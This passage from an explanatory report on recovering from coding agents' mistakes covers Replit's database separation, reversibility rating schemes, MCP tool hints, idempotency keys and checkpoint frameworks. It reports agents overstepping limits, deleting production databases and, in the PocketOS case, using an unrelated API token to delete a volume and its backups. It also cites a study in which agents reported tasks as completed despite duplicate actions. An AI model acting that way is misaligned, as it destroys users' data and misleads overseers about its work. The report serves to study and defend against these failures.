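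Lemkin later called the project a demo app, although the deleted data was real. He said he had lost about 100 hours of work.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Replit first released this change as a beta for new apps. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, and said Replit was working on a planning mode in which the agent could not change code. According to SaaStr, the company also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation so that the agent could suggest a rollback when one was available.

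### Separate databases, separate recovery

Replit's agent now makes its changes in a development database and cannot modify the production one. For most apps, it can read live data through a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. This protects data much better than a code freeze written into a prompt, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

The agent's changes can still reach production when the user publishes the app, because Replit applies any structural changes made in development, including dropped columns, to the production database. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy of production and waits for approval. If a column has been renamed, Replit drops the old column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

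Because there are two databases, there are also separate recovery methods:

| Method | Database | Available restore points | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Development | Any checkpoint the agent created | Yes |
| Point-in-time recovery | Production | Any second in the last 7 days, or up to 28 days on higher plans | Yes, with 7 days |
| Scheduled backups | Production | One a day, kept for 7 days, or up to 28 on higher plans | No |

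Replit's documentation is inconsistent about whether a checkpoint rollback includes the development database by default. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects "Database" under additional options. The current version of *Data recovery* doesn't mention this option and states that the files, the development database and the agent's memory all return to the checkpoint together. An earlier version of that page told users to select the option, so Replit probably changed the default during 2026 and didn't update *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. The confirmation dialog lists what a rollback will affect, so users can check before they proceed.

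If the rollback leaves the database out, the restored code can run against a schema that has changed since the checkpoint. If it includes the database, the user loses any test data entered since then. The agent creates checkpoints at milestones, such as after finishing a feature or before trying to fix a serious problem, so the nearest one may date from well before the mistake.

A checkpoint rollback never changes the production database, and restoring that database leaves the code as it is. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

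Users can shorten the point-in-time window to as little as six hours or turn it off, and a longer window costs more in storage. Extending the window doesn't bring back history that Replit has already discarded. With the default setting, point-in-time recovery can't undo an agent's mistake that nobody notices for eight days. Replit's *September 4, 2026* (2026) announced the daily backups, which are a cheaper way to keep a month of restore points on the higher plans, but each restore could lose up to a day's data.

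After restoring a production database to an earlier moment, the user can go back further but not forward again, so choosing the wrong time can permanently lose good data. Replit lets users browse the old tables in a read-only view first, which is the safest way to find the right moment.

Development databases created since 4 December 2025 run on Replit's own infrastructure instead of Neon, while production databases remain on Neon. Brewster and Chávez's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* describes Replit's tools for making an agent's work reversible as instant filesystem copies, versioned databases and isolated sandboxes. The Neon branches Soto describes are therefore the earlier design for these checkpoints, although the idea of saving code and data together is the same.

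### A production database used as a test database

Replit's separation protects only the databases that Replit manages. Developers who connect an agent to their own database have to restrict the agent's access themselves. In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to the production database of a personal web project. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the resulting loss to 28 July and relies on the developer's own report on Reddit.

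The agent was repairing the project's schema with Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. To find out what a project's migration scripts produce, older versions of Prisma wipe a disposable "shadow database" and then run all the scripts in it. Madden explains that Prisma wipes this database on every run, without a prompt, because it is supposed to contain nothing of value. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

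In an article for SecurityLab, Antipov lists the losses as nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migration scripts. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared completely because the old scripts didn't include them.

The developer recovered only part of the data from backups. Most of the rest could be recovered or rebuilt because copies survived elsewhere, but the developer still had to reconstruct parts of the site and refill the database. A backup also helps only if the agent can't delete it. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes another case, in which an agent working for the software company PocketOS deleted both the production database and its backups with one API call.

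This mistake would have been hard to catch by reading the command, because "diff" suggests a comparison that changes nothing, and the address that made the command dangerous would have been harmless if passed to a different option.

Madden, who works for Prisma, blames the tools more than the agents. Prisma 8 compares schema versions without connecting to any database, so it needs no shadow database, and it has no command for wiping a database. Antipov puts more weight on access, since the agent could run destructive commands on live data without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation. Prisma's redesign should prevent this error for people who upgrade. But Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Withholding those credentials therefore prevents many more kinds of mistake.

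### Restoring everything or copying back one column

Restoring even a complete backup can erase newer data if people have kept using the database. Suppose an online shop's production database contains 5,000 customers at 10:00, when the agent creates a checkpoint. At 10:20, a change drops the column that holds delivery instructions. The site no longer uses that column, so it keeps working, and nobody notices until warehouse staff ask about the missing instructions at 10:45. By then, 300 new customers have signed up, 120 before the change and 180 after it.

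Restoring the whole database to 10:00 brings back the instructions for the original 5,000 customers but deletes all 300 new customers. Point-in-time recovery can return the database to the second before the mistake at 10:20, which keeps the first 120 new customers. The other 180 signed up after the mistake, so any restore point that includes them also includes the mistake. Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database, not just one missing table, and can replace newer data. In this example, it would also undo every order and change of address made since the chosen time.

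With branching, the developer can leave the live database running and recover only the column:

1. Create a branch of the database as it was just before 10:20.
2. Export two columns from the branch's customer table: each customer's ID and delivery instructions. This gives 5,120 rows.
3. Add the missing column, still empty, to the live customer table.
4. Load the exported rows into a temporary table in the live database, here called `saved`.
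5. Copy each instruction to the customer with the same ID.
6. Check the result, then delete the temporary table and the branch.

The fifth step takes one command:

```sql
UPDATE customers
SET delivery_instructions = saved.delivery_instructions
FROM saved
WHERE customers.id = saved.id;
```

| Method | Customers whose instructions return | New customers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything to 10:00 | 5,000 | 0 of 300 |
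| Restore everything to just before 10:20 | 5,120 | 120 of 300 |
| Copy the column from a branch | 5,120 | 300 of 300 |

The last 180 customers have no instructions to recover, because the column didn't exist when they signed up. Copying the column back is a compensating action that restores the old instructions to the live database and keeps the new customers.

Copying works cleanly here because nobody could write to the column after the agent dropped it. Suppose the agent overwrote the shop's prices at 10:20 and staff corrected some of them by 10:45. Copying all the old prices back would erase those corrections. A safer rule is to replace a price only if it is still the one the agent wrote, much as Copilot CLI's newer rewind skips files that have changed since Copilot's last edit. This requires a record of the prices the agent wrote, which a second branch from just after the mistake could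 provide.

Copying also requires someone to work out exactly what the agent damaged. This is easy for a single column, but after hundreds of changes across 22 tables, it may be quicker to restore everything and then add the later records again. The developer would need to export those records before the restore, since Replit can't move a production database forward afterward. Some of those records may also refer to others, as an order refers to a customer, so the developer has to add the customer back before the order.

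A full restore makes more sense when the database has gained no useful data since the mistake, or when the mistake damaged nearly everything. It is also simpler for a development database that only one person uses. On Replit, a user who needs only a few old production values can look them up in the read-only history view and enter them by hand instead of restoring the database.

### The column dropped in the invented session

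The agent's fourth action dropped a column from the development database. The shop's live customer records are in the production database, so they still have that column and will lose it only if someone applies the same change there.

If the developer had built the shop on Replit, a checkpoint rollback under the current default would restore both models.py and the dropped column, including its data. With another coding agent, the developer would have to restore the database separately, using a branch, point-in-time recovery or a backup. Returning the whole development database to the minute before the drop would usually be acceptable because customers don't write to it, but any colleagues who share it would lose their recent test data too.

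Without an older copy, the developer could add an empty column so the restored models.py works again, then fill it with new test data. That would be enough to continue development but would not recover the original values.

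## Remote services and external APIs

Replit can roll back a customer's development database because it stores both the database and its history. In the invented session, the payment company and the email provider keep their own records, which the developer can't overwrite. Microsoft warns VS Code users that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse network requests, and no other local checkpoint reverses them either.

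A restore has to write the old state back, but a remote service accepts only the requests its API supports. The service's owner decides whether a change can be undone, for how long and by whom. A payment company may offer refunds, but it won't let a business reset the company's records to how they stood at 10:00, because that would erase every payment other businesses had taken since then. Other people also act on the new state as soon as it exists. After a mistaken charge, the cardholder's bank lowers the balance, and the cardholder may read the receipt and complain before the developer notices the error.

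### One charge, from the agent to the payment company

Suppose the agent charges the customer by running a script called charge.py:

| Step | What a local checkpoint can capture |
|---|---|
| 1. The model requests the command `python charge.py` | The project files and the conversation, including this request |
| 2. The script builds a message with the customer's identifier and the amount, $20 | The message, but only in a snapshot of the machine's memory taken at that moment |
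| 3. The script encrypts the message and sends it | Nothing new, though a monitor could log the address that the script contacted |
| 4. The payment company gets approval from the customer's bank and records the charge | Nothing |
| 5. The company sends back the charge's identifier, which the script prints and the harness adds to the conversation | The printed reply |

If an agent makes a mistaken charge through a payment API, restoring the machine and the conversation to a point before the charge can make it harder to refund, because the rollback removes the charge's identifier, which a refund request normally needs. The payment company's website should still list the charge, but the developer has to know to look there.

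### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, the company's founder, Crane, wrote that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.

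The agent looked for a credential that would allow this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a `curl` command that called Railway's `volumeDelete` operation. Railway's API deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. A Cursor checkpoint could not have reversed it, because the database wasn't in the workspace.

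Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and the source of the token, but differs from Crane's on why the token was so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The token used in this incident gave access to everything in the account.

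When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The volume actually held production data. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the action.

The backups disappeared along with the database. Crane blamed Railway for storing a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab gave a slightly different explanation, that the API call also triggered a deletion of the backups, which made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. Abdelwahab added that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups.

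PocketOS first restored a three-month-old copy of its database. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, as their customers arrived to collect cars. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, PocketOS's payment company, was still billing them.

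Railway then recovered the newer data. Abdelwahab says the customer got "all their data" back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane confirmed the recovery, and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, says in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) that the restore took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. By then, Crane had waited more than 30 hours to learn whether recovery was possible. The data came back because Railway had another copy and chose to use it, and PocketOS could not have started that recovery itself.

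If someone had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, they could have recovered it within 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added a delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*, a thread on Railway's help forum, suggests that the delay covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. In August 2026, Railway still warned that its volume backups don't protect against deleting the volume, and recommended exporting the database for that purpose.

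### Five classes of reversibility

Whether PocketOS could undo the deletion depended on the request's route, the copies that existed and who could use them. *Can You Undo It?* turns such conditions into a rating that a harness can look up before it runs a tool call:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes no external state | Act freely |
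| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known second action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit permission |

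A change is R1 if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or user already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. If we consider only how the data could be restored, a deletion in Railway's dashboard was R1 for 48 hours. The deletion through the API was R3 because restoring the data required Railway's staff.

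A call with several effects gets the rating of its worst effect, and a tool missing from the registry counts as R4. A developer can lower a rating, for example by having the harness save a file before each edit. If the save fails, the original rating applies again.

The scheme is strictest about disclosure. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. No setting can lower the rating while the action still discloses something. Incidental notifications are exempt. If closing an issue also emails its followers, the rating depends on whether someone can reopen the issue. Without this exemption, much ordinary office work would be R4, but people could dispute the rating when a notification contains something private.

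### How well the classes work

The scheme's developers rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers with help from AI, placing 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. The software that applies the ratings passed all 738 checks. Because the expected answers came from the same rules the software follows, this result shows that it applies the rules consistently but doesn't show that the ratings are right.

One of the developers also reviewed 150 of the tools and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This wasn't an independent check either, because the reviewer gave 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. Still, someone who helped design the scheme agreed with the registry's ratings only about half the time, so other users will probably disagree about them too.

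Another test used recordings of 2,158 agent runs, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to count where the scheme would have paused for approval. In this version, once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. The scheme would have paused the harmful action in all 29 recorded attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separates reading from writing. All 11 extra cases came from treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the scheme would have paused 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times, so the finer classes didn't reduce interruptions for users.

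The experiments on recovery are more convincing because they involved making real changes and then trying to undo them. In one, an agent made a Git commit and then a contributor made another. The documented command for undoing the agent's commit instead removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row. Both undo commands would have been safe if nobody else had been making changes, but a developer can rarely assume that about a remote service.

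The researchers also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored the text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. The same tool call can therefore belong in different classes on different machines.

All of these recovery experiments ran on local test data. None involved a payment company or an email provider, so the ratings for those services are based on judgement.

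### A second scheme and its ratio

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have only an acceptable substitute for one, and irreversible actions have no practical inverse or substitute. They call the fourth class "idempotent" and define it as actions that don't change the world, such as reading a file or querying a database.

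The paper uses "idempotent" in an unusual way, to describe operations that change nothing. In computing, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $20 and deleting a file are both idempotent, though both change something. The paper's formula, exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), fits this broader meaning, so it would include deleting .env.local. But the paper's examples and proofs depend on the narrower meaning, for which "read-only" would have been a clearer name.

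From these classes, Zhai and colleagues calculate a reversibility ratio for a task *T*:

ρ(*T*) = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If the shop's agent had three read-only tools, a file editor with an exact undo, a tool for charging cards and one for sending email, the ratio would be 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The developer can calculate this before the agent starts. Adding a tool with no exact undo lowers the ratio.

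The ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* with unavoidable costs if the user changes the request. For 30 actions and a ratio of 0.67, that would be 10. But an agent that reads files 28 times, charges one card and sends one email has taken only two such actions. The inference depends on an unstated assumption about how often the agent uses each tool. A shell also doesn't fit the ratio, because this one tool can perform actions from every class. Although the ratio roughly describes the tools an agent has been given, it is a poor predictor of how much cleanup a mistake will take.

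The two schemes disagree most clearly about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. They judge an action by whether its result is acceptable under the user's new instructions. *Can You Undo It?* rates a sent email R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget it. The stricter rating is more useful for deciding whether an agent may act without approval, and the looser one for deciding what to do after the email has been sent.

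### Five common actions

Applied to actions that coding agents often take, the definitions lead to these verdicts:

| Action and assumptions | *Can You Undo It?* | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Push a commit to a private repository; nobody has fetched it, and the agent may overwrite the branch | R1 | Reversible |
| Push the same commit, but colleagues have fetched it | R2, using a new commit that cancels it | Compensable |
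| Publish a package to a public registry | R4 | Compensable, if a corrected version is acceptable |
| Charge $20; the agent may issue a refund at a known cost | R2 | Compensable, or irreversible once the payment has settled |
| Email a receipt to a customer | R4 | Compensable |
| Post an API key on a public page | R4 | Compensable, if the owner replaces the key before anyone uses it |

An action's class can change if the assumptions change. Pushing a commit to a public repository is R4 because it publishes the commit's contents. If each push also updates the live website, the push is classified by the effects of that update. Withdrawing a package from a registry stops new downloads from there, but people who already have the package keep it.

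The charge is R2 only if a refund fully makes up for it. If the payment company's staff have to approve the refund, the charge is R3. If the $20 charge overdraws the customer's account, the refund won't cover the bank's fee, and the shop may not be able to predict the total cost.

The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, but this doesn't retrieve any data that someone copied with it before then. A leaked list of customers' addresses is worse, because the shop can't replace the addresses. Both leaks are in class R4, although the leaked key may take five minutes to contain and the leaked addresses can't be contained. *Can You Undo It?* therefore warns against using its classes as a measure of severity.

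### What MCP tools declare about themselves

The MCP servers that connect agents to outside services can describe each tool to the client, the program that calls it for the agent. In its schema, Model Context Protocol (2025) defines four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes and not only add things | True |
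| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

Here "idempotent" has its usual meaning. The hint matters only for tools that change something, and Zhai and colleagues exclude all such tools from their idempotent class.

Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might approve a read-only tool automatically but ask before running a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The defaults are worst-case values, so a client should ask for confirmation before running a tool without hints. In practice, many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

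A client can't verify a hint, because it receives only the tool's description and, after a call, its result. A server could label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files when the agent calls it, and a client that trusted the label would skip the confirmation step that might have stopped the deletion. According to the schema, clients should therefore never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. While the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it knew it couldn't trust. In the final version, each client decides how much weight to give a hint. Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, which is a low standard because the software may come from a stranger.

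Even accurate hints are a poor guide to whether an action can be undone. A server could truthfully describe tools that make a charge or send an email as non-destructive, because they only add a payment or a message. Deleting a file is destructive, but a saved copy can restore it. MCP Blog (2026), an unofficial site, describes a proposed `reversibleHint` that would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. The protocol's July 2026 revision didn't add it, since Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes to these hints.

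To measure how much the existing hints miss, *Can You Undo It?* translated the hints of 481 tools into its own classes and compared the results with its registry. Every open-world tool that wasn't read-only counted as R4. The two differed for 118 tools. For 20 of these, the hints would have let the agent act without approval where the registry required it, and for 41, the hints would have required approval where the registry did not. The translation could never produce R2, because no hint indicates that a compensating action exists. The registry's ratings are drafts, so a disagreement does not establish that the hints are wrong.

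The hints also cover only calls that go through an MCP tool. The PocketOS agent sent its request from the shell, so no server had labelled it. Railway now recommends its own MCP server, which offers a fixed list of tools and keeps no tokens on disk, but an agent that finds a powerful token elsewhere can still bypass it. For firm guarantees, the protocol's maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxes. A credential's permissions also provide a firm guarantee, because the service itself enforces them. If Crane's token had allowed only changes to web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion.

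## Actions repeated after a checkpoint is restored

When a restore removes an agent's record of what it has done, the agent may repeat an action, such as a charge, whose effects remain.

Suppose the agent in the invented session had billed the right customer, and the developer goes back only because the site no longer starts. In Claude Code, the developer restores both the files and the conversation to the original request, then sends it again. If the agent repeats its six actions, the results are:

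| Action | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|
| 1. Edit models.py | The same edit, made to the restored file |
| 2. Delete .env.local | An error, because the file is still missing |
| 3. Start the development server | A second server, or an error because the first is still running |
| 4. Drop the column | An error, because the column is already gone |
| 5. Charge $20 | A second charge, so the customer has paid $40 |
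| 6. Email the receipt | A second email |

The errors for actions 2 and 4 could alert the agent that something has already happened. The payment company and the email provider, however, would normally report success, because a shop may have good reasons to charge or email the same customer twice.

### The $20 charge with an idempotency key

An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a request so that the service carries out repeated copies only once. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works. The shop's program chooses a key, such as a long random string, and sends it with the charge. Stripe makes the charge and saves its response under that key. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe compares its details with those of the first:

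| Second request | What Stripe does | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Same key, same details | Returns the saved response | $20 |
| Same key, different amount | Returns an error | $20 |
| New key | Makes a new charge | $40 |
| Same key, after Stripe has deleted it | Makes a new charge | $40 |

Stripe may delete idempotency keys after 24 hours in the first version of its API, while the second version has a 30-day window. For the first version, Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers who still don't know a request's outcome after 24 hours to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one. Claude Code keeps its snapshots for about 30 days, so a developer can restore a checkpoint after a first-version key has expired.

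Stripe advises programs that may restart to save the idempotency key and send it with every attempt. If charge.py instead generates a random key each time it runs, the repeated charge gets a new key. If the script saves the key in a project file created after the checkpoint, a restore may delete that file. If the file already contained the key at the checkpoint, the restore keeps the key.

The key is safer if it is derived from something that exists independently of the agent. Stripe suggests using a shopping cart's ID. The shop could use the invoice number, which stays the same however often the developer restores a checkpoint.

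*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent's identifier and the action's type, contents and time period, so the model doesn't have to remember it. But an action repeated in a later period gets a new key, and so does an email that the model rewords.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models on simulated services whose replies sometimes arrived late or not at all. In the part of the study where every service accepted idempotency keys, agents resent in-progress requests with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. They made up a new key for two other retries, and both caused duplicates. Agents also rarely noticed their duplicates. In the main experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

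Li didn't test restores. A restored agent may see no sign of its first attempt, which makes duplicates harder to avoid than after a timeout, when the agent can tell that its request may have gone through. Many services also don't accept keys. In Li's more realistic setup, only two of the eleven kinds of request that could cause duplicates accepted a key, and sending email wasn't one of them.

### Why the second request may differ

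An ordinary program restarted from a saved state usually runs the same instructions on the same data and so sends the same request, but a restored agent has the model write the request again. The model's output usually involves some randomness, so if it generates a reference number for a payment, the number will probably be different the second time.

Developers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the highest-scoring token, but its output can still vary. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

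According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), this affects language models because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip groups its additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the resulting tiny differences can change which of two closely matched tokens scores higher. Everything the model writes afterward builds on a different token.

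*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often a model's output changes when the same prompt is repeated at temperature zero. The output differed about a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small, older models, so current ones may behave differently.

The prompt often changes after a restore too. The developer may reword the request, and AgentRewind adds a note about the failed attempt. Gemini CLI, however, saves the one pending call with the checkpoint and offers it again unchanged.

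### ACRFence

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, simulated a bank that recognises a repeated transfer by its reference number, which the model supplies. In ten trials, the agent, Claude Code running the open model Qwen3-32B, made a transfer, returned to a checkpoint from before it and continued. The transfer went through twice in all ten of these trials, and in none of the ten trials without a restore.

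This small test of one model shows that a bank's duplicate check can fail when the model makes up the reference number, but it does not show how often restores cause duplicates in practice. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks and tools they surveyed, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in the automation tool n8n.

A restore can also bring back a one-time approval that the agent has already used. In two trials, a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected it.

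The researchers propose a system called ACRFence, which would sit between the agent and its tools:

1. It logs each irreversible tool call, including the arguments and the result.
2. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that show the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.
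3. If the purpose is the same, ACRFence returns the logged result without running the call.
4. If the purpose is different, it blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires an explicit new branch before the agent can continue.

In the original session, the agent billed the wrong customer. If the developer restored the checkpoint and corrected the name, ACRFence would block the new charge and show the old one. Seeing the old charge would be useful because the log could contain the identifier needed for a refund, which the rewind had removed from the conversation.

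Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model it would use to compare calls could misclassify them. If the model mistook a repeat for a new action, ACRFence would block the call, and the customer would pay twice only if someone then opened a new branch. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a customer owed $20 on each of two invoices and the model treated the second charge as a repeat of the first, the agent would receive the old success message and the shop would never collect the second $20.

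A better model would not always prevent this. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proves a related limit for software that resumes interrupted agents. If an accidental repeat and a deliberate one arrive as identical messages in identical circumstances, no rule can handle both correctly. Even a rule that chooses at random will be wrong at least half the time on one of them. ACRFence's model might have other information that distinguishes them, but if everything it sees is the same, the same limit applies. Including the invoice number in every charge would distinguish the two.

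ACRFence would also struggle with a charge made by running `python charge.py`, because that tool call contains neither the amount nor the customer's name.

### How five frameworks resume

Khan's main subject is agent frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. Many of them save an agent's progress so that it can wait for a person's approval or continue after a crash. Khan specifies six properties that such a framework should have:

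- **Prefix continuation:** the agent continues from the last saved state and does not rebuild it from the starting values.
- **Effect exactly-once:** no action takes effect twice on the same branch.
- **Fork determinism:** if a person deliberately returns to a decision and answers it differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- **Checkpoint validity:** the framework refuses to save data that breaks its own format rules.
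- **Consume-once:** each approval counts only once.
- **Recovery determinism:** the same saved state always leads to the same decision about what to run again.

The main tests used ordinary Python functions in place of a language model, so any duplicates came from the frameworks. Khan counted the actions separately from each framework's own records. The tests covered five frameworks in releases current in July 2026, though not every property in each:

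| Framework | Main results |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Did not repeat finished work after a pause, but did after a crash; ignored a changed answer; saved invalid data without a warning |
| CrewAI | Repeated finished work after a restore |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Passed with one way of pausing; with the other, repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph | Repeated nothing, but could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
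| AutoGen AgentChat | Passed on the three properties tested |

Khan ran LangGraph with three storage backends: the computer's memory, an SQLite file and a PostgreSQL server. The faults in the table appeared with all three because they come from the part of LangGraph that runs the agent, so changing the database would not fix them.

CrewAI's documentation says restoring a checkpoint doesn't repeat completed work. In Khan's test, a completed step did run again, but the final saved total was still correct because CrewAI had rebuilt it from the starting values. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have been charged twice, and CrewAI's records would have looked normal.

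In LangGraph, a person who approved an action, then returned to the same checkpoint and refused it, also got the result of the approval. Khan repeated this test with two Claude models running the agent, and it happened in all 80 runs.

When answers to an approval request arrived one after another, LangGraph used the approval only once. When two processes answered the same request at nearly the same time, the approved action ran twice in all ten trials with SQLite and with PostgreSQL. With 16 processes, it ran 16 times. LangGraph doesn't durably record the approval as used until the approved step finishes, so a slow step leaves more time for duplicates. Khan's add-on, REMIT, can record the approval as used before the step starts, and when it did, the action ran once in every trial.

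An idempotency key saved before the action would prevent many of these duplicates, because they don't depend on a model rewriting the request. Changing when the framework saves its progress would not be enough. If it saves after charging a card, a crash between the two steps may lead it to charge again, and if it saves "charged" first, a crash at that point may mean it never charges the card.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and deliberately caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint save. An action was repeated or missing in 90 workflows when the action came first, and in 93 when the save came first. These rates apply only to failures at that moment, which may be rare, but they show why the service has to help, for instance by accepting idempotency keys.

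### Files and conversation from different moments

Wu and colleagues also compared which state each kind of checkpoint leaves out:

| What the checkpoint saves | Systems tested | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's own records, such as the conversation, progress and results | LangGraph, CrewAI | Project files and running programs |
| Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere on the machine |
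| A sandbox's files and memory | E2B | Any agent records kept outside the sandbox |

None of the five systems includes outside services in its checkpoints. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks on each system, restored a random checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches that could affect the task. In 67% of the 1,735 runs, the restored state no longer matched state that the checkpoint had left out. In 28%, all on Hermes or Cline, the restored parts came from different moments. E2B had neither problem.

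An outside effect outlasted the agent's record of it in only 2.3% of runs. But few of the tasks used outside services, so this figure is weak evidence about agents that handle payments. Both Zheng and colleagues and Wu and colleagues show that an attacker who can influence an agent's tools or instructions could deliberately trigger these kinds of failures.

Cline lets users restore files without the conversation, and Hermes removes only the latest turn of the conversation when it restores a file snapshot. The agent may then rely on an outdated result, like the malware scan described earlier. References such as "now" and "current state" can also become misleading, because their meaning depends on circumstances outside the checkpoint. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such references.

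The conversation can also revert to an earlier point while the files stay unchanged. A Cursor user reported this in *Agent chat rolls back to a stale snapshot after idle sleep*, a thread on Cursor's forum last active on 30 August 2026. After the user's Mac had been asleep for a few hours, the chat showed an error and went back to an earlier point without anyone asking for a restore. The files still contained a finished phase of work, including changes to about five source files and a new set of tests. The user noticed and did not click "Try again", which might have repeated the same tool calls.

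Cursor replied that the work and stored chat history were intact and that only the context loaded into the chat had reverted. It agreed that retrying could repeat completed tool calls, advised starting a new chat with a short recap, and said it was already looking into the problem. A second user described a similar loss after clicking Stop. In one case, the agent found a branch it had pushed itself and concluded that someone else must be working on the project. Neither user reported a duplicated action.

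In the invented session, restoring only the files would be safer than restoring the conversation too. The conversation would still show that the agent had charged the customer and sent the receipt, and would probably include the identifier needed for a refund. The developer would have to tell the agent that models.py had returned to its earlier version. A developer who rewinds the conversation as well should first copy the charge's identifier, then tell the agent in the next message that it has already made the charge.

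## Runtimes that reverse actions with a second action

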